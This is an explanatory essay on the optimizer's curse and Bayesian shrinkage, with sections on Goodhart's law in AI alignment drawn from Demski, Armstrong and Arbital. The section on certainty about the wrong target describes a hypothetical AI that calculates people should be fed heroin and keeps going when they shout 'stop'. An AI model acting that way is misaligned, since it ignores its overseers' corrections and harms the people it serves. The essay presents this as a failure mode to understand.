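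Gui and colleagues found no such failure among the top scores in 59 of the 65 combinations, so their evidence doesn't support the claim about the default, at least for moderate searches. It gives more support to the claim about prediction. A fault that affects only the top thousandth of scores has little effect until a search covers about a thousand options, so a test with 32 responses would almost certainly miss it. Gui and colleagues also needed tasks with answers they could check. For goals such as giving good advice, developers may have no reliable way to tell whether the highest-scoring outputs are still the best.

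## How Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimates

When the executive halved each new project's estimate before comparing it with a refit, she was using a simple form of the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose. The general form, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, has four steps:

1. Before seeing any estimates, choose a prior for the options' true values.
2. Describe how accurate the estimates are, by giving the distribution of estimates for an option of given true value.
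3. When the estimates arrive, use Bayes' rule to combine them with the prior, and calculate each option's posterior mean.
4. Choose the option with the highest posterior mean.

The calculation is short if the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ and independent of the true value. Then

posterior mean = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

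Moving an estimate toward the prior mean in this way is called *shrinkage*. The *shrinkage weight*, w, is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after shrinkage. The formula averages the prior mean and the estimate as if they were two measurements of the same quantity, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance.

Suppose the prior has a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $20 million, and the executive is choosing between a familiar refit and an untried technology.

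| Option | Estimate | Error size | Shrinkage weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried technology | 150 | 100 | 0.04 | 5.8 |
| Familiar refit | 12 | 2 | 0.99 | 11.9 |

For the technology, the prior variance is 400 and the error variance is 10,000, so the prior mean gets 25 times as much weight as the estimate. For the refit, the error variance is only 4, so the estimate gets 100 times as much weight as the prior mean. The ranking therefore reverses, and the technology would need an estimate above about 309 to come first. The study of the technology barely reduced her uncertainty about its true value, lowering the standard deviation from 20 to 19.6.

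This isn't a penalty for risk. If the estimate for the technology had been −150, shrinkage would have raised it to −5.8.

In the table of three projects at the start, the estimates were 7, 8 and 12 million, with error sizes of 1, 3 and 4 million. If the company's projects are worth 9 million on average, with a standard deviation of 4 million, the posterior means are 7.1, 8.4 and 10.5 million. The innovative investment still comes first, but it is really worth 9 million and the warehouse is worth 10 million, so she still picks the wrong project. It falls short of her expectations by 1.5 million instead of 3 million. Shrinkage makes her expectations right on average over many decisions, but she can't use it to find out whether she has overestimated or underestimated a particular project.

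### Why expected disappointment is zero

The proof in modsimopt doesn't require normal distributions. Here v(i) is the posterior mean of option i, and k is the option with the highest posterior mean.

1. Take all the decisions in which the executive sees exactly the same set of estimates, V. Her choice depends only on the estimates, so she chooses the same option k every time.
2. Across those decisions, the true value of option k averages v(k), because that is the definition of a posterior mean.
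3. Her average disappointment over those decisions is therefore zero. The same is true for any other set of estimates, so her overall average is zero too.

In symbols, E[v(k) − μ(k)] = E[v(k) − E[μ(k) | V]] = 0.

The earlier theorem, that the highest raw estimate is too high on average, averaged over the errors with the true values fixed. This one holds the estimates fixed and averages over the true values that could have produced them. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning" because a decision maker knows the estimates, but not the true values, when she chooses.

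For a given true value, a posterior mean is generally biased. If the untried technology is worth 50 million, its posterior mean will average only about 2 million, so she will usually underrate it. Her posterior means will be too high on average for some true values and too low for others, and these errors cancel only when averaged over the whole prior.

A similar argument shows that no other way of using the same estimates leads to better choices on average. For any set of estimates, each option's average true value is its posterior mean, and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest one. modsimopt adds this step because Smith and Winkler don't address it explicitly. Bayesian modeling also helps when choosing several projects at once. *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo, 2014) shows that it raises both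 the expected value of the selected projects and the expected number of them that belong in the truly best portfolio.

Bayes' rule gives a whole distribution for each true value, which matters to anyone setting aside money for bad results. In the earlier example, a single project had an estimate of 20 million, an error size of 4 million and a posterior mean of 14.5 million. Someone who ignored the prior would put the chance of a true value below 13.4 million at 5%. Under the posterior distribution, which has a standard deviation of 2.8 million, the chance is about 35%.

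Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, found that stricter risk limits can make this mistake worse. The limits reduce the actual risk of the chosen portfolio, but they can reduce its estimated risk even more, so managers may believe they have risks under better control than they do.

### Why a Bayesian can ignore the selection

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian has no reason to treat a result differently because it was selected for being extreme. The posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, including the fact that an option came first. This answers one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who objected that shrinkage only produces new estimates, so choosing the highest of those should bring the problem back. Many statisticians would sympathize with the objection, since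 they usually do treat selected results differently.

Senn (2008) illustrates the point with a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gave each an estimate whose error had a standard deviation of 2. In half the runs he kept one option at random, and in the other half he kept the one with the highest estimate. The shrinkage weight should be 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. When he fitted a line relating true values to estimates, its slope was 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the winners, a difference due to chance. In either group, an option with an estimate of 3 has a true value of 0.6 on average.

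The weight stays at 0.2 however many options there are, but the correction grows with the overestimate because shrinkage removes 80% of the winning estimate, which tends to rise as options are added. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 3.4 and shrinkage removes 2.8. With a hundred, the highest averages 5.6 and shrinkage removes 4.5. Both corrections equal the average overestimate.

Senn explains that anyone who can state the prior already knows how true values are distributed in general. The other nine options are just a random sample from that population, and using the prior already compares the winner with the population as a whole.

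modsimopt raises another puzzle. If the prior is very wide, w is close to 1 and the posterior means are nearly the same as the raw estimates. How can choosing the highest posterior mean cause no disappointment when choosing the highest raw estimate does? The answer is that if true values really are that spread out, the best option nearly always comes first and there is hardly any overestimate to correct. For a hundred options with errors of size 1, the overestimate is 1.77 if the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10 and 0.025 if it is 100.

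The proof holds only if the executive's prior matches the real distribution of true values. If she assumes that distribution has a standard deviation of 100 when it is really 1, she will hardly shrink the estimates, and nearly all of the 1.77 overestimate will remain. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, writes that Bayesians have traditionally considered their inferences immune to selection, but finds the matter less clear-cut.

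### Learning the prior from the options

Few executives could state the average and spread of the true values of all the projects they might be offered. A *hierarchical model* lets them estimate these from the options themselves. It assumes that the options' true values come from a common distribution, whose unknown mean and spread have their own prior.

Senn's example is a laboratory that tests a class of chemically similar drug compounds. In his units, compounds in general have a mean activity of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error variance is 0.5. If the laboratory has tested only one compound and it scores 3, its posterior mean is 2. If the laboratory has also tested 99 others from the same class, and their scores average 1, its conclusion about the first compound should depend on how much of the variance lies between compounds of the same class and how much between classes.

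| Share of variance within a class | Posterior mean of the compound that scored 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 |

If compounds within a class are all alike, the score of 3 must be luck, and the best guess is close to the class average. If they vary a lot, the good results for the other 99 raise the guess, because this class is evidently better than most. If all the variance is within classes, no class is better than another, so the other results are irrelevant.

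Once the laboratory has used all the scores to estimate a compound's value, it makes no difference whether that compound ranked first. This holds only if the laboratory uses every score. When Senn repeated his simulation with options grouped into classes and again looked only at each option's own estimate, the lines for winners and random options no longer matched.

Senn found this dependence on the prior disturbing. The share of variance within a class is irrelevant with one compound but may be crucial with two or more, and a single class provides little evidence about it. He concludes that a Bayesian can't easily avoid relying on prior experience or describe what that experience is.

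With more options, analysts can estimate the spread of the true values, often using *empirical Bayes* methods, which estimate the prior from the data and then treat it as known. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the error variance, so subtracting σ² leaves τ².

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* contains a good test case, with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box has a label showing the number of coins plus some noise. The first label reads 50 and has no noise. The other nine read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and the noise in each is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, although all nine really contain 45 coins. Someone who knows only the labels and the size of the noise could reason as follows:

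1. The nine labels average 48.6, and their variance is 71.5.
2. The noise has a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5.0 for real differences between the boxes.
3. The shrinkage weight is 5.0/71.5, or 0.07.
4. The label of 60 therefore shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4, and the box that certainly holds 50 coins is the better choice.

This works only narrowly, and a different way of estimating the weight would give the wrong answer. The best-known is the *James–Stein estimator* of 1961, which doesn't assume that the true values come from any distribution. Gu, in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, derives the idea for n estimates with errors of size 1:

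1. Multiply every estimate by 1 − b. The average squared error is then (1 − b)² + b²A, where A is the average of the squared true values.
2. This is smallest at b = 1/(1 + A). The fraction that survives is then A/(A + 1), which is the shrinkage weight with τ² = A and σ = 1.
3. Nobody knows A, but the squared estimates average about 1 + A. James and Stein therefore set b to n − 2 divided by the sum of the squared estimates.

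With three or more options, James–Stein shrinkage toward zero reduces the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. If the true values are all zero and each estimate has an error variance of 1, the average squared error falls from 1 to at most 2/n, where n is the number of options. For a hundred options, that is 0.02.

A version that shrinks toward the average of the estimates uses n − 3 in place of n − 2. For the nine boxes, it keeps 30% of each label's distance from the average instead of 7%. The label of 60 then shrinks only to 52, and the wrong box ranks first. Nine labels are too few to show whether the boxes differ slightly or moderately.

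The James–Stein guarantee applies to the total error across all options, but an executive cares most about the winner. Suppose 99 options are worth zero and one is worth 5. A is then 0.25, and the best common weight is 0.2. The average squared error falls from 1 to 0.2, but the estimate for the one excellent option shrinks from about 5 to about 1.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) proposes a shrinkage method for companies that run many experiments. In its model, each experiment's true effect has its own prior variance, drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces a very large value. This makes very large effects more plausible than under a single normal prior, so the model can shrink an exceptional result less than the rest. In simulations and in tests at Meta, the method reduced bias more than existing methods did.

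With thousands of options, analysts can avoid choosing a shape for the prior. *Tweedie's formula* states that, for normal errors of size 1,

posterior mean = z + d/dz ln p(z),

where z is an option's estimate and p(z) is the density of all the estimates at that point. Above the peak of the distribution, the density falls as z increases, so the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. If the estimates are normal with mean 0 and variance τ² + 1, the second term is −z/(τ² + 1), which gives the usual shrinkage weight. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists use the formula to correct the apparent effects of DNA variants, estimating p(z) from the whole set. It is hardest to use for the winner, because there are few other estimates nearby from which to judge the slope.

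All these methods assume that the options are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the estimates the analyst has no reason to expect more of one than another. *Shrinkage and hierarchical models* gives the example of Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, who predicted the 1970 batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 at-bats. A true .260 hitter's average over 45 at-bats has a standard deviation of about .065 from luck alone. If true averages have a mean of .260 and a standard deviation of .034, a player who starts at .400 should expect to hit about .290 from then on. But if one of the players were a pitcher, he would need a prior with a lower mean, because pitchers are known for weak hitting. Likewise, an executive should not shrink her estimates for plant refits and untried technologies toward the same average if she has reason to think that one kind is usually better.

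### Errors that rise and fall together

If several estimates use the same oil price forecast, each one contains information about the errors in the others. Suppose the executive knows that a refit is worth 8 million, and her analysts estimate it at 11 million using that forecast. She should suspect that the forecast is too high and lower the other estimates that depend on it.

Kettunen and Salo give the general formula for normal distributions, which they credit to Smith and Winkler:

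posterior means = m + B(V − m), where B = Σ(Σ + S)⁻¹.

Here m is the list of prior means and V is the list of estimates. Σ is a table, or *matrix*, containing the variances of the true values and measures of how strongly each pair moves together. S is the corresponding matrix for the errors. With one option, B equals w.

For example, two projects might have estimated values of 6 million and 4 million. Both true values have a prior mean of zero, and the standard deviations of the true values and the estimation errors are all equal.

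| What moves together | First posterior mean | Second posterior mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Errors (correlation 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| True values (correlation 0.8) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

When the errors move together, most of the gap between the projects remains after shrinkage, but both posterior means are lower because both estimates could be too high for the same reason. The projects are probably about equally good when their true values move together, so most of the gap between the estimates is noise.

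Treatments in a clinical trial often share one control group, so the errors in their estimated effects are positively correlated. *Estimation in multi-arm two-stage trials with treatment selection and time-to-event endpoint* shows that, for errors of a given size, this correlation lowers the largest possible overestimate of the selected treatment's effect.

However, methods that learn the prior from the options can go wrong when the errors are shared. Hawinkel (2025) proved that Tweedie's formula is biased when the estimates depend strongly on one another. One reason is that a shared error moves all the estimates together, so they spread out less than they would with independent errors. Suppose there are many options, true values and errors both have a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The estimates will vary around their own average with a variance of about 1.2 instead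 of 2. An analyst who assumes independent errors will subtract 1, conclude that the true values have a variance of only about 0.2, and keep 17% of each estimate's distance from the average instead of the correct 83%. To correct the bias, Hawinkel widens the estimated distribution before applying the formula.

### Many small choices in one decision tree

Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, studied a problem with many separate choices. Suppose there are two ways of teaching mathematics, and which one works better depends on the school district. Officials want to use the better method in each district and to predict the resulting national average score.

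A *decision tree* represents such a problem with branches for choices and for chance. A tree with only choices or only chance is fairly easy to evaluate, because the maximum of several groups' maximums is the overall maximum, and the average of equal-sized groups' averages is the overall average. Here officials have to average the pupils' scores for each method, take the higher average in each district, and then average over districts, and they can't merge or reorder these steps.

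The obvious estimate uses the higher observed average in each district, and it is too high. If the two methods are equally good and each method's average in each district has an independent error of size 10 points, the higher one overstates the true score by 5.6 points on average. The national figure will be about 5.6 points too high whether there are 20 districts or 2,000, because the errors in the selected averages tend to be upward and so don't cancel out.

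Rogard and colleagues tried two corrections. The first is a *parametric bootstrap*, which measures the bias in simulated data:

1. Pretend that the observed averages are the true ones, say 60 and 50 points in one district.
2. Simulate new averages by adding random errors of size 10 to each, many times over.
3. The higher simulated average comes to about 62, which is 2 points above the pretended best of 60.
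4. Subtract those 2 points from the original estimate, leaving 58.

If both methods are really worth 55 points, the bootstrap corrects too little in this example because the observed averages are further apart than the true ones. The bias is then 5.6 points, not 2.

The second correction is a hierarchical model, which shrinks each district's result for a method toward that method's average across all districts. The model estimates from the data how much districts differ. It combines all their data if they appear not to differ at all, and leaves each district's estimate unchanged if they appear to differ enormously.

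The researchers simulated 20 districts with three pupils per method in each. Both corrections reduced the bias similarly. The paper concludes that shrinkage also reduced variance, whereas in simpler problems it usually lowers variance but increases bias. One sentence in the results instead attributes an increase in variance to the Bayesian method, but it seems to have the two corrections reversed.

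When the two methods were almost equal nationally and the data were noisy, choosing the one with the higher observed average sometimes picked the better method as often as the hierarchical model did, or more often. This doesn't contradict the proof that posterior means lead to the best choices, because the proof assumes a correct prior and the model's prior had to be estimated from 20 districts.

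Rogard and colleagues measure bias against the true score of the better method, so their measure leaves out regret, the shortfall from choosing the worse method. Suppose the two methods' true scores in a district vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and officials have no data. The better method's expected score is 5.6 points above that average, but officials can only guess which method is better, so the expected score of their choice is just the average. To predict their results, they should use the posterior mean of the method they choose, not the expected score of the better one.

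In July 2026, Gelman compared the two papers in *The optimizer's curse*. He considers Smith and Winkler's paper better than his own, mainly because they make a stronger case that the problem matters. They study one choice among many options with different amounts of uncertainty, while he and his coauthors study many choices between two options, and he regards both as cases of one general principle. He also writes that the curse makes a naive estimate of a decision's value too optimistic but doesn't make the decision itself bad. That fits a choice between two teaching methods tested on equal numbers of pupils, when there is no prior reason to favor either. But in the choice between the refit and the untried technology, trusting the raw estimates leads to a worse decision, which gives up an expected 11.9 million for an expected 5.8 million.

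## When the prior or the error sizes are wrong

In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser calls Smith and Winkler's remedy "rather straightforward". The formula is simple, but the claim that it removes the curse depends on four premises:

1. The analysts' hypotheses include the truth.
2. Their error sizes are right.
3. They can calculate the posterior means.
4. The quantity they estimate is the one they want.

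If any of these is false, the highest posterior mean can be too high on average, just as the highest raw estimate is.

### Error sizes that are too small

In the choice between an untried technology and a familiar refit, the technology had an estimate of 150 million and an error size of 100 million. Shrinkage lowered the estimate to 5.8 million, so the refit ranked first at about 12 million. Now suppose the analysts wrongly believe that the technology's error size is only 20 million. That equals the standard deviation of the prior, so they keep half of the estimate and rank the technology first at 75 million. It is still worth only 5.8 million on average, so the executive gives up about 6 million by choosing it.

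The analysts don't need to be that far off to make this mistake. The technology ranks first whenever they put its error size below about 68 million.

The estimate itself should have made them suspicious. An estimate as high as 150 million would occur less than once in 10 million studies if the error size really were 20 million, but about once in 14 if it were 100 million.

Analysts can easily understate an error size, because a study's reported margin of error usually covers only chance variation. Adam Salisbury, a researcher at GiveWell, notes that such margins leave out doubts about the study's design and about what caused the effect. Suppose chance variation gives an estimate an error size of 5 million, and differences between the study and the planned project add an independent error of 12 million. The total is √(5² + 12²) = 13 million, more than twice the reported figure.

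The damage can be much greater when analysts choose among many projects. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 million, and the analysts assume an error size of 20 million for every project. That is correct for 99% of the projects, but the other 1% have an error size of 100 million. The table gives averages, in millions, for the project with the highest posterior mean.

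| Number of projects | Chance that a misjudged project wins | Winner's calculated posterior mean | Winner's true value | True value if all error sizes were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 43 | 28 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 87% | 80 | 12 | 46 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 128 | 10 | 54 |

A longer list helps the executive if the error sizes are right but hurts her if 1% of them are wrong, because each additional misjudged project is another chance of an enormous estimate. The analysts halve such an estimate when they should remove 96% of it. Arbital makes the general point that a very wide search tends to find and amplify any large flaw in the prior or in the error sizes.

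Overstated error sizes also cost money. If the analysts put the refit's error size at 50 million, they would shrink its estimate from 12 million to 1.7 million and pass it over. But because overstating the error size pulls a promising project down the ranking and understating it keeps the project near the top, funded projects are more likely than the rest to have understated error sizes.

### A prior that is too wide or in the wrong place

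The shrinkage weight depends only on the ratio of the error size to the prior's standard deviation. If the analysts know that the technology's error size is 100 million but think that true values have a standard deviation of 100 million instead of 20 million, they will again arrive at 75 million.

modsimopt expects priors to be too wide in general, because people who know little about the options will spread their beliefs widely. Some of the curse then remains. In the earlier example of 100 projects whose true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1 million, the winner fell short of its raw estimate by 1.8 million on average. An executive who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 million will keep 80% of each estimate instead of half, and the winner will still fall short of its posterior mean by 1.1 million.

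A very wide prior can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a gambler has one coin that he knows lands heads 60% of the time, and 1,000 others that are fair, though he doesn't know that. For each of the 1,000, he considers every chance of heads equally likely, and he flips each one ten times. If a coin lands heads k times in n flips, the posterior mean of its chance of heads under this prior is (k + 1)/(n + 2). At least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly land heads nine or more times, which gives it a posterior mean of at least 83%, so he will prefer it to the coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

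A hierarchical model would help him, because the 1,000 results vary no more than they would if every coin were fair. It would help much less if he had only three unknown coins.

The prior mean matters most for the options analysts understand least. If untried technologies actually lose 30 million on average instead of breaking even, the correct posterior mean is −23 million, not 5.8 million. The same mistake about refits would change the refit's posterior mean by only about 0.3 million.

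### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski once wrote that Bayesian estimates overcome the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. He withdraws that claim in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*

The proof that posterior means cause no disappointment assumes that the prior is right. If it isn't, the analysts' posterior means might regularly be a third too high. Demski points out that updating on new results by Bayes' rule alone doesn't guarantee that such a bias will disappear.

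Many guarantees about Bayesian learning require *realizability*, the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose this assumption fails because someone believes that a fair coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails could easily differ by 100, which makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favor of one of the false hypotheses. Later flips can swing the odds just as far the other way, but more data will never lead this person to 50%, because it isn't one of the hypotheses.

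An executive has the same problem if her model allows only normal errors and the real ones are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example with Student's t distribution, a project with an estimate of 10 was worth 0.41 on average, but would have been worth 2.5 if the errors had been normal. She could learn the exact standard deviation of the errors from her records and still calculate 2.5. Her model would be reasonably accurate for ordinary estimates but inaccurate for the extreme ones, which a search selects.

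Demski thinks realizability is an unrealistic assumption for anyone making decisions in the real world. People and AI systems are small parts of that world, so it is far more complicated than any model they could use.

### Calibration

Demski argues that *calibration* addresses regressional errors better than Bayesian learning does. Estimates are calibrated if raising or lowering all those at a given level would not improve them. In an example from the discussion of *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, options with an estimated value above 0.99 are worth only 0.5 on average. A calibrated method would lower those estimates, so options with estimates of about 0.989 would move to the top.

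This correction is about the estimates themselves, so it is hard to express as an ordinary hypothesis about the world. Demski adds that some well-calibrated methods have no satisfactory Bayesian form. One is *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Calibration requires results from earlier options with similar estimates. A wide search often produces an estimate higher than any the executive has seen before, so she has no such results to correct it with. Demski accepts this limitation and says calibration therefore doesn't solve the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

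Calibrated estimates can also become misleading when the mix of options changes. Suppose half of the projects with estimates of 10 million are refits worth 12 million each, and half are new technologies worth 8 million. The estimates are right on average. But if the company considers only new technologies, every project with an estimate of 10 million will be worth 2 million less than estimated.

### Posterior means that are only approximate

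Analysts with the right hypotheses and error sizes may still be unable to calculate the posterior means. If the answers to fifty yes-or-no questions all depend on one another, analysts have about 10¹⁵ combinations to consider. In practice, they simulate a small sample of the possibilities or simplify the model, and both introduce new errors.

Suppose a company is considering 1,000 technologies, each with a posterior mean of 5.8 million and a posterior standard deviation of 19.6 million. A program estimates each posterior mean by averaging 100 random draws, which gives an error size of about 2 million. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be too high by about 6.4 million on average, which is more than the posterior mean itself. The optimizer's curse therefore also applies to approximate posterior means, because choosing the highest one favors technologies whose posterior means were overestimated.

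Errors from random draws are fairly easy to deal with. Using 10,000 draws for each technology would reduce the overestimate to about 0.6 million, and because the program can measure the size of these errors, it could also shrink the results a second time. Errors from a simplified model are harder to deal with because, if the model treats related risks as independent, more draws will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error from that assumption.

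### Averaging over several possible goals

The executive knows she wants profit, but people who build AI systems often can't state exactly what they want. Some researchers therefore propose giving a system several possible goals, each with a probability, and letting it maximize the average. Demski is skeptical because averaging several slightly wrong goals produces another slightly wrong goal. The average may withstand a stronger search than any one of the goals would, but he sees no reason to expect it to withstand every search, however strong.

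Relying on the average can also mean sacrificing the right goal. Suppose the first goal in this table is right, and the system has to choose between two plans.

| Goal | Probability | Score for plan A | Score for plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 30% | 6 | 11 |
| Third | 30% | 6 | 11 |
| Average | | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The system chooses plan B, which is worthless according to the right goal, even though that goal is the most probable of the three. Demski roughly calculates that a goal is guaranteed to be taken into account only if its probability is above one half. If every goal's score runs from 0 to 1 and the right goal has probability p, sacrificing it completely lowers the expected score by up to p and raises it by at most 1 − p through the other goals. When p is below one half, the gain can be larger than the loss.

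He acknowledges that this is the worst case. Plausible goals usually have a lot in common, since people considered them plausible for similar reasons. So a plan that does very badly on one will often do badly on the others. But he doesn't know how far this holds for plans that a powerful search has selected.

A reader suggested that the system could ask people whenever its goals conflict over a plan. Demski replied that asking has downsides, and that some conflicts might remain after people had answered everything they could. He also mentioned raising each score to the power of its goal's probability and multiplying the results, instead of averaging the scores. Plan A would still score 6, but plan B would score 0, because a single score of zero makes the product zero. He expected this rule to have its own problems.

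### Armstrong's defense of averaging

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, defends averaging. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he argues that maximizing expected value can work well as long as it accounts for all the uncertainty and all the knowledge that people have.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move between left, middle and right squares. One possible goal gives it a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it a point for each turn on the right. If the left-hand goal has a probability of 50.1%, the robot will go left and stay there forever.

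That seems unfair to the other goal, which is almost as probable, but Armstrong concludes that the policy is reasonable. Someone who favors the right-hand goal, and has to approve the policy before knowing which goal will get the 50.1%, does better with an even chance of having the robot on the right all the time than with having it go back and forth and waste turns crossing the middle. Armstrong concludes that people fear such results only because they know something about their real goals that the example leaves out.

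It leaves out *diminishing returns*, meaning that each additional unit of something is worth less than the one before. Suppose the robot has 100 hours to divide and can move without losing time. If each goal's score is proportional to the hours spent on its side, the robot will spend all 100 on the left. If each score is the square root of the hours, it will spend 50.2 hours on the left and 49.8 on the right. In Armstrong's own version, the reward for another visit falls with the logarithm of the number of visits so far, and the robot keeps returning to both sides forever.

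Armstrong gives four conditions under which people needn't be very afraid of a system that maximizes an average of goals:

- It uses the average over all the goals, not just the most probable one.
- The right goal is among them, and its probability isn't unfairly low.
- The goals' scores are on comparable scales.
- The scores include any diminishing returns.

If goals are scored on different scales, a goal with a 1% probability and scores up to 10,000 can outweigh one with a 99% probability and scores up to 100. Rescaling the scores largely fixes this. Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to ensure. Methods for learning goals often give simpler goals a higher probability, and what people want is probably complicated.

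He also responded to Demski's rule about one half. The rule applies if the right goal's score is roughly proportional to the resources it gets, but losing something essential may be a disaster. If the first goal in the table gave plan B a score of −10 instead of 0, plan B's average would fall to 2.6 and the system would choose plan A.

In the later *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong considers more cautious rules, such as judging each plan by its lowest score on any goal. He argues that anyone who adopts such a rule should have a good reason to think it will work, and could build that reason into the average instead. He accepts that the problem remains whenever the average leaves out key variables.

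Armstrong told Demski that he fully accepts the need for realizability, and both think that representing uncertainty about goals helps. They differ mainly on whether anyone can meet the conditions. Armstrong hopes to define the right goal as the output of a procedure for working out what people want, which would put that goal among the hypotheses by definition. Demski doubts that people have an exact goal for such a procedure to find.

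### Certainty about the wrong target

Even a perfect posterior mean is useless if it measures the wrong thing. Arbital separates three quantities that are easy to confuse, and gives them letters that differ from Smith and Winkler's:

- V is what people really value.
- T is the formal target that they give to an AI system, hoping that it means V.
- U is the system's current estimate of T.

As the system learns more, U gets closer to T. Nothing it learns about T brings T closer to V.

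More accurate estimates can then lead to a worse choice. Suppose the executive tells her analysts to estimate profit over five years, although she cares about the company's long-run value. One project would earn 20 million in five years and then drive away most of the customers, so its long-run value is −5 million. The alternative is a refit worth 8 million by either measure. The prior for five-year profit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 million.

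| Error size for five-year profit | Estimate | Posterior mean | Her choice | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.0 | Refit | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 19.8 | Project | −5 |

When the analysts know little about the project, shrinking their estimate keeps her from choosing it. Better research removes that protection because the analysts become certain about the five-year profit but learn nothing about later years.

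Arbital describes a more extreme version, in which an AI system's target defines human values by reference to human brains. At first, the system has little information about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about its target. If they warn it that killing the housecat is bad, it heeds the warning. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and calculates that, under the definition it was given, the best outcome is to feed people heroin. The scan has supplied everything the definition requires, so if people shout "stop", the system gets no new evidence about its target and carries on.

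Keeping the system permanently uncertain about its target might not help, because if no evidence could ever settle what the target is, people's shouts might not count as evidence either. According to Arbital, a system so cautious that it avoids anything people might conceivably dislike might never act at all, and its programmers would probably add exceptions for cases that seemed safe. A powerful search could find mistakes in those exceptions.

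This argument is about hypothetical systems, and its strength depends on how large the gap between T and V is where T is highest. In Garrabrant's example, where the goal and proxy are normally distributed, the gap did little harm. But the argument still shows that being uncertain about the target and being wrong about it are separate problems, and that shrinkage deals only with the uncertainty.

### The debate about charities

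Choosing between charities raises most of these difficulties at once. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), Chris Smith argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic for the kinds of decisions that charitable funders face. Smith had worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years and was mainly responsible for its most important cost-effectiveness analyses.

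He accepts that the remedy may work very well for an organization with plenty of records of its estimates and the measured results. Most charitable programs have no such records, and some causes are so new that nobody could have collected any yet. He calls the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people don't have.

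Chris Smith, for example, imagines estimating the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire brain, in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. Suppose that preparing for it would do 10 million units of good if it happens. The expected value of preparing is then 1,000 units with the first estimate, 100,000 with the second and 10,000 with the compromise. A well-understood project worth 20,000 units could look much better or much worse than preparing, depending on which estimate he uses.

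Some people suggest treating all possibilities as equally likely when you know nothing about which is true. Chris Smith thinks this works only in some situations. If a friend is waiting one block away and you don't know in which direction, treating every direction as equally likely will get you there soon enough. But if researchers have tested a vitamin supplement at one dose and a charity gives three times as much, it is dangerous to assume that the extra vitamins are equally likely to do more or less good than expected. It would be better to ask an expert.

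Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's cofounder, recommended that people take a less formal approach and rely on an intuitive prior that draws on everything they know. Chris Smith agrees about taking intuition seriously, but doesn't think this should be called Bayesian. His reason is that people who could describe their intuitive prior could also do the formal calculation, which Karnofsky said is rarely reasonable.

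Readers who defended Bayesian methods replied that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the curse, because someone who ranks charities by gut feeling will still choose the one that feels best, and gut feelings also contain errors. They also argued that a flawed prior is better than none, and that critics should say which method does better. Chris Smith answered that he was pointing out a hard problem and didn't claim to have a complete solution.

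The defenders have a point, because a correction doesn't always have to be precise. Suppose an evaluator compares 15 well-studied programs with 15 speculative ones. In both groups, the number of lives a program saves per million dollars has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The error size is 50 for the well-studied programs and 200 for the speculative ones.

| Group | Highest estimate | Lives it really saves |
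|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 194 | 155 |
| Speculative | 388 | 78 |

An evaluator who compares the raw estimates will usually choose the speculative program and save about half as many lives. One who shrinks the estimates will choose the well-studied program more often than not, as long as she assumes an error size above roughly 120 for the speculative programs. The true figure is 200, so she can underestimate it substantially and still benefit. But this comparison has only two groups, and she knows which group each program belongs to. In a search of thousands of options where a few have much larger errors than anyone suspects, an equally rough guess could fail badly.

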